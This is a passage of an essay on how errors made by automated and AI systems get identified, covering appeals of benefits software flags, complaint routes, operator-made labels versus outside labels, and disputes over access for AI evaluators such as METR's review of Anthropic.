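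### Cases that affected people start

Appeals and complaints can add cases that the operator left off its list. When an appeal goes to a court or tribunal, the operator no longer decides whether the software was wrong. Suppose a quarter of the 400 people whom the benefits software wrongly flagged appeal, along with 5% of the 600 whom it correctly flagged. If the tribunal decides every case correctly, 100 of the 130 appeals succeed.

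The agency could then report that appeals overturned 10% of its flags, while a campaigner could report that 77% of appeals succeeded. The actual error rate is 40%. The 10% is still useful as a minimum, because the software made at least those 100 mistakes.

Appeals also reveal only the mistakes that somebody has a reason to contest. None of the 200 people whose undeclared income the software missed will complain. People who do have good reason to complain may not know that software judged them, or may not be able to afford months without payments. An agency could make appeals more informative by telling people what evidence it used and continuing payments until the tribunal decides.

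A complaint may change little if it goes back to the operator, as police complaints about ShotSpotter alerts do. Outside groups can refer cases for people who can't complain, as Airwars did after strikes in Yemen. Under the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken its rules can complain to a national authority, which can investigate without the operator's permission.

### The case for operator labels

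Operators have good reasons to do some of the labelling themselves. A benefits officer may know that two claimants share a name, and a military may have footage that no journalist has seen. Operators can also label a case in minutes, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic took almost three months. Some also look for their own mistakes, as Meta did when its audit found that an AI judge was no better than chance.

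Secrecy can also be legitimate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking trade secrets to rivals. If faster AI progress is dangerous, publishing what speeds it up could do harm beyond reducing the company's profits. But a person who knew about past dealings with the companies said the information companies want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

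Outsiders also make mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. Airwars and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reached very different minimum death tolls for Somalia.

These are reasons to give outsiders access, but not to give operators sole control. The benefits officer can explain the shared name to the checker, who can confirm it. The operator can label cases immediately and mark those labels as provisional until someone outside has checked a random sample. METR changed its view after seeing Anthropic's data, which suggests that some outside errors come from a lack of access. If the two sides still disagree, they can publish both labels with the evidence so that a third party can examine the dispute.

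Secret evidence is harder to handle. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, recently asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

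Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for the report by 11 December. This is a strong answer to the trade-secrets argument, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. An agency with trained staff and legal penalties for disclosure might be a safer recipient than a committee of politicians.

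Outside access to AI companies depends largely on their goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and both can refuse requests for information. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of evaluators. A legal right of access would matter most when an evaluator's findings are bad for the company, because the company then has the most reason to refuse the next request.
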